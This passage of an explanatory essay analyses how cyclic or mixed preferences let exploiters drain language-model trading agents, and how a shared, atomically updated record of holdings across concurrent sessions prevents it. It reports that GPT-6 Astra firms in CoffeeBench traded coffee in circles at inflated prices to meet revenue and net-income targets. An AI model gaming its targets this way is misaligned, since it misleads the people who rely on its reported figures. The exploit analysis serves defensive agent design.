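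A model might also choose in cycles without having a cyclic preference at any moment. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's choices can come from several rankings, each consistent, so the choices look incoherent only when combined.

Suppose a model uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking, best first | Swaps A for B? | Swaps B for C? | Swaps C for A? |
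|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, C, B | No | Yes | Yes |

The model accepts each leg of the usual cycle two times in three. If it picks a ranking at the start of a conversation and keeps that ranking until the end, nobody can complete a lap within the conversation, because the model refuses one leg under every ranking. But an exploiter can start a new conversation for each offer and repeat the offers that the model refuses. This takes an average of 1.5 conversations per leg and 4.5 per lap. The case resembles that of Rabinowicz's married couple.

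There is a simple way to tell a mixture like this from a genuine cycle. Every ranking accepts at most two of the three legs, so a model that only switches between rankings must satisfy

*p*(A to B) + *p*(B to C) + *p*(C to A) ≤ 2

where each *p* is the probability that it accepts the swap. The mixture in the table gives exactly 2. A model that accepts each leg nine times in ten gives 2.7, and no mixture of rankings can explain that.

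*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applied a more general version of this test to seven moral principles, which form 21 pairs and can be ranked in 5,040 ways. A computer checked whether any weighted mixture of those rankings would reproduce how often a model chose each principle in each pair. The check used all 5,040 rankings because, with seven options, choice frequencies can satisfy the inequality for every group of three and still fit no mixture.

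The model in the table passes this test, but an exploiter with enough separate conversations can still take all its money. To prevent this, the model would have to use the same ranking in every conversation or consult a record that covers them all.

### AI agents that buy and sell

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which AI assistants look for a service and businesses send them proposals. The assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first without waiting to compare it with another.

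If an agent like this had cyclic preferences, it would be easy to lead around the cycle. Even in a crowded market, the exploiter would only have to reply faster than honest dealers to make every trade with it himself. But the assistants were choosing between rival offers for the same service, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid to get back something they had already owned.

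In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models haggled over a camera. The final price was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and it was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. One buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480 before agreeing.

The price these buyers will pay for a camera therefore depends partly on how the bargaining began. If a low opening offer also made such an agent sell cheaply, a trader could sell it a camera after opening high, then buy the camera back for less after opening low. The agent would lose money and end up with the same goods it started with, without having any cyclic preferences.

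AI agents have made circular trades on purpose. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put language models in charge of competing coffee roasters. When two firms run by GPT-6 Astra each had a target of $20,000 in revenue, they sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price, which let each record $30,000 in sales. They did this in every run. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second firm with the same target, it turned down the proposed trade, saying the revenue would have no economic substance.

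Both firms agreed to the whole plan and the payments cancelled out, so this wasn't a money pump. But it is a warning about what an agent should record. Each firm began and ended with 30 kg of coffee, so a record of holdings would have shown no gain. The revenue figure counted only half of the exchange. An agent with a revenue target could have a complete record of a circular trade and still want to make it.

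Two GPT-6 Astra firms also traded in a circle when their target was net income and the accounting rules didn't revalue inventory at the end of the period. If a firm's books still value coffee at the $1,000 a kilo it paid, the firm looks richer than it is. An agent that ranks its holdings by one number has the same weakness if it values goods at what it last paid for them. An exploiter could raise the price each time the goods went around the circle, and the agent would record a gain.

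None of these experiments, on people or on AI agents, compared offers made under one name with the same offers spread across several names, so we have no measurement of how much more an exploiter earns by splitting the cycle. A small change to Chu and Chu's method would provide one. Half of the subjects would deal with one experimenter throughout, and the other half with three people who seemed unconnected. If people protect themselves by remembering partners, the second group should go through more laps before stopping. Some subjects in each group could also see a running list of what they had owned. If the list is as effective as earlier sections suggest, it should remove most of the difference between the groups.

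### One account in three sessions

An AI agent's memory depends partly on its developer, who can keep a separate memory for each session (one continuous conversation or task), for each user, or for the whole account from which the agent trades.

Who counts as a "user" depends on the agent's job. If the agent shops for one person, that person is the user, and a memory kept for each user can include every seller the agent deals with. If the agent runs a shop, its customers are the users, so a memory kept for each user is a separate record of each trading partner.

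| A shop's agent keeps memory by | What it can look up before the third leg | Does this reveal the lap? |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The current conversation | Only if all three trades happen in it |
| Customer | Earlier dealings with this customer | Only if all three trades are under one name |
| Account | Every trade the account has made | Yes, if the record is up to date |

Keeping the record up to date is harder for an AI agent than for a single shopkeeper, because many copies of the agent can serve different customers at once. Suppose an account holds an A, a B, a C and $10. Three customers open sessions at the same moment, and each offers one leg of the cycle. Each session looks up the account's opening holdings and calculates how its swap would change them.

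| Session | The account gives | The account gets | What this session expects the account to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and $1 | B | Two Bs, a C and $9 |
| Second | B and $1 | C | An A, two Cs and $9 |
| Third | C and $1 | A | Two As, a B and $9 |

None of the expected holdings has the same goods as the opening holding, so none is dominated. All three swaps pass the check and go through. The account now holds an A, a B, a C and $7.

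The agent remembered what it had held, and it applied the right rule. The check failed because each session compared its swap with a record that didn't include the other two. Checking the swaps one at a time, and updating a shared record after each, gives a different result:

| Swap | What the account would hold | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two Bs, a C and $9 | Accept |
| Second | A B, two Cs and $8 | Accept |
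| Third | An A, a B, a C and $7 | Refuse |

The third session refuses because its swap would return the account to the same three goods it once held with $10. The goods return to one of each only after all three swaps, so whichever session comes last will refuse, and the account loses at most $2 in fees.

The check and the update have to happen as a single step. If a session checks the record and then spends a minute writing to the customer before it enters the swap, another session can check the old record in the meantime. Each session should also enter its swap as a change, such as one A less, one B more and $1 less. If all three sessions instead saved the cash balance they had each calculated, the record would show $9 when the account had $7.

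Updating the record every night wouldn't be enough. On the second day, three more sessions could each check a swap against an A, a B, a C and $7. Each swap alone would again lead to a combination of goods that isn't in the record, so all three would pass. The account would have $4 that night and $1 the night after. On the fourth day, each session would see the same $1 in the account and agree to spend it, leaving the account $2 in debt. An agent that compared its closing holdings each night could notice the loss and stop trading, but only after losing the first $3.

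A busy shop may not want every session to wait while another one finishes. Sessions could enter their swaps in the shared record as pending, each with a number, before checking them. Each session then counts only the swaps with lower numbers than its own, waits until those are settled, and decides. The first two sessions accept and the third refuses, as they would have done one at a time. Without the numbers, if all three entered a swap and then counted everything pending, each would find a complete lap and refuse, so the account would turn down two purchases it could have made.

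The example works equally well if the three customers are one exploiter with three sessions open at once under the same name. If the agent keeps a record for each customer but updates it only when a session ends, all three sessions will use the same old record. The exploiter can then split the cycle across them without needing extra identities.
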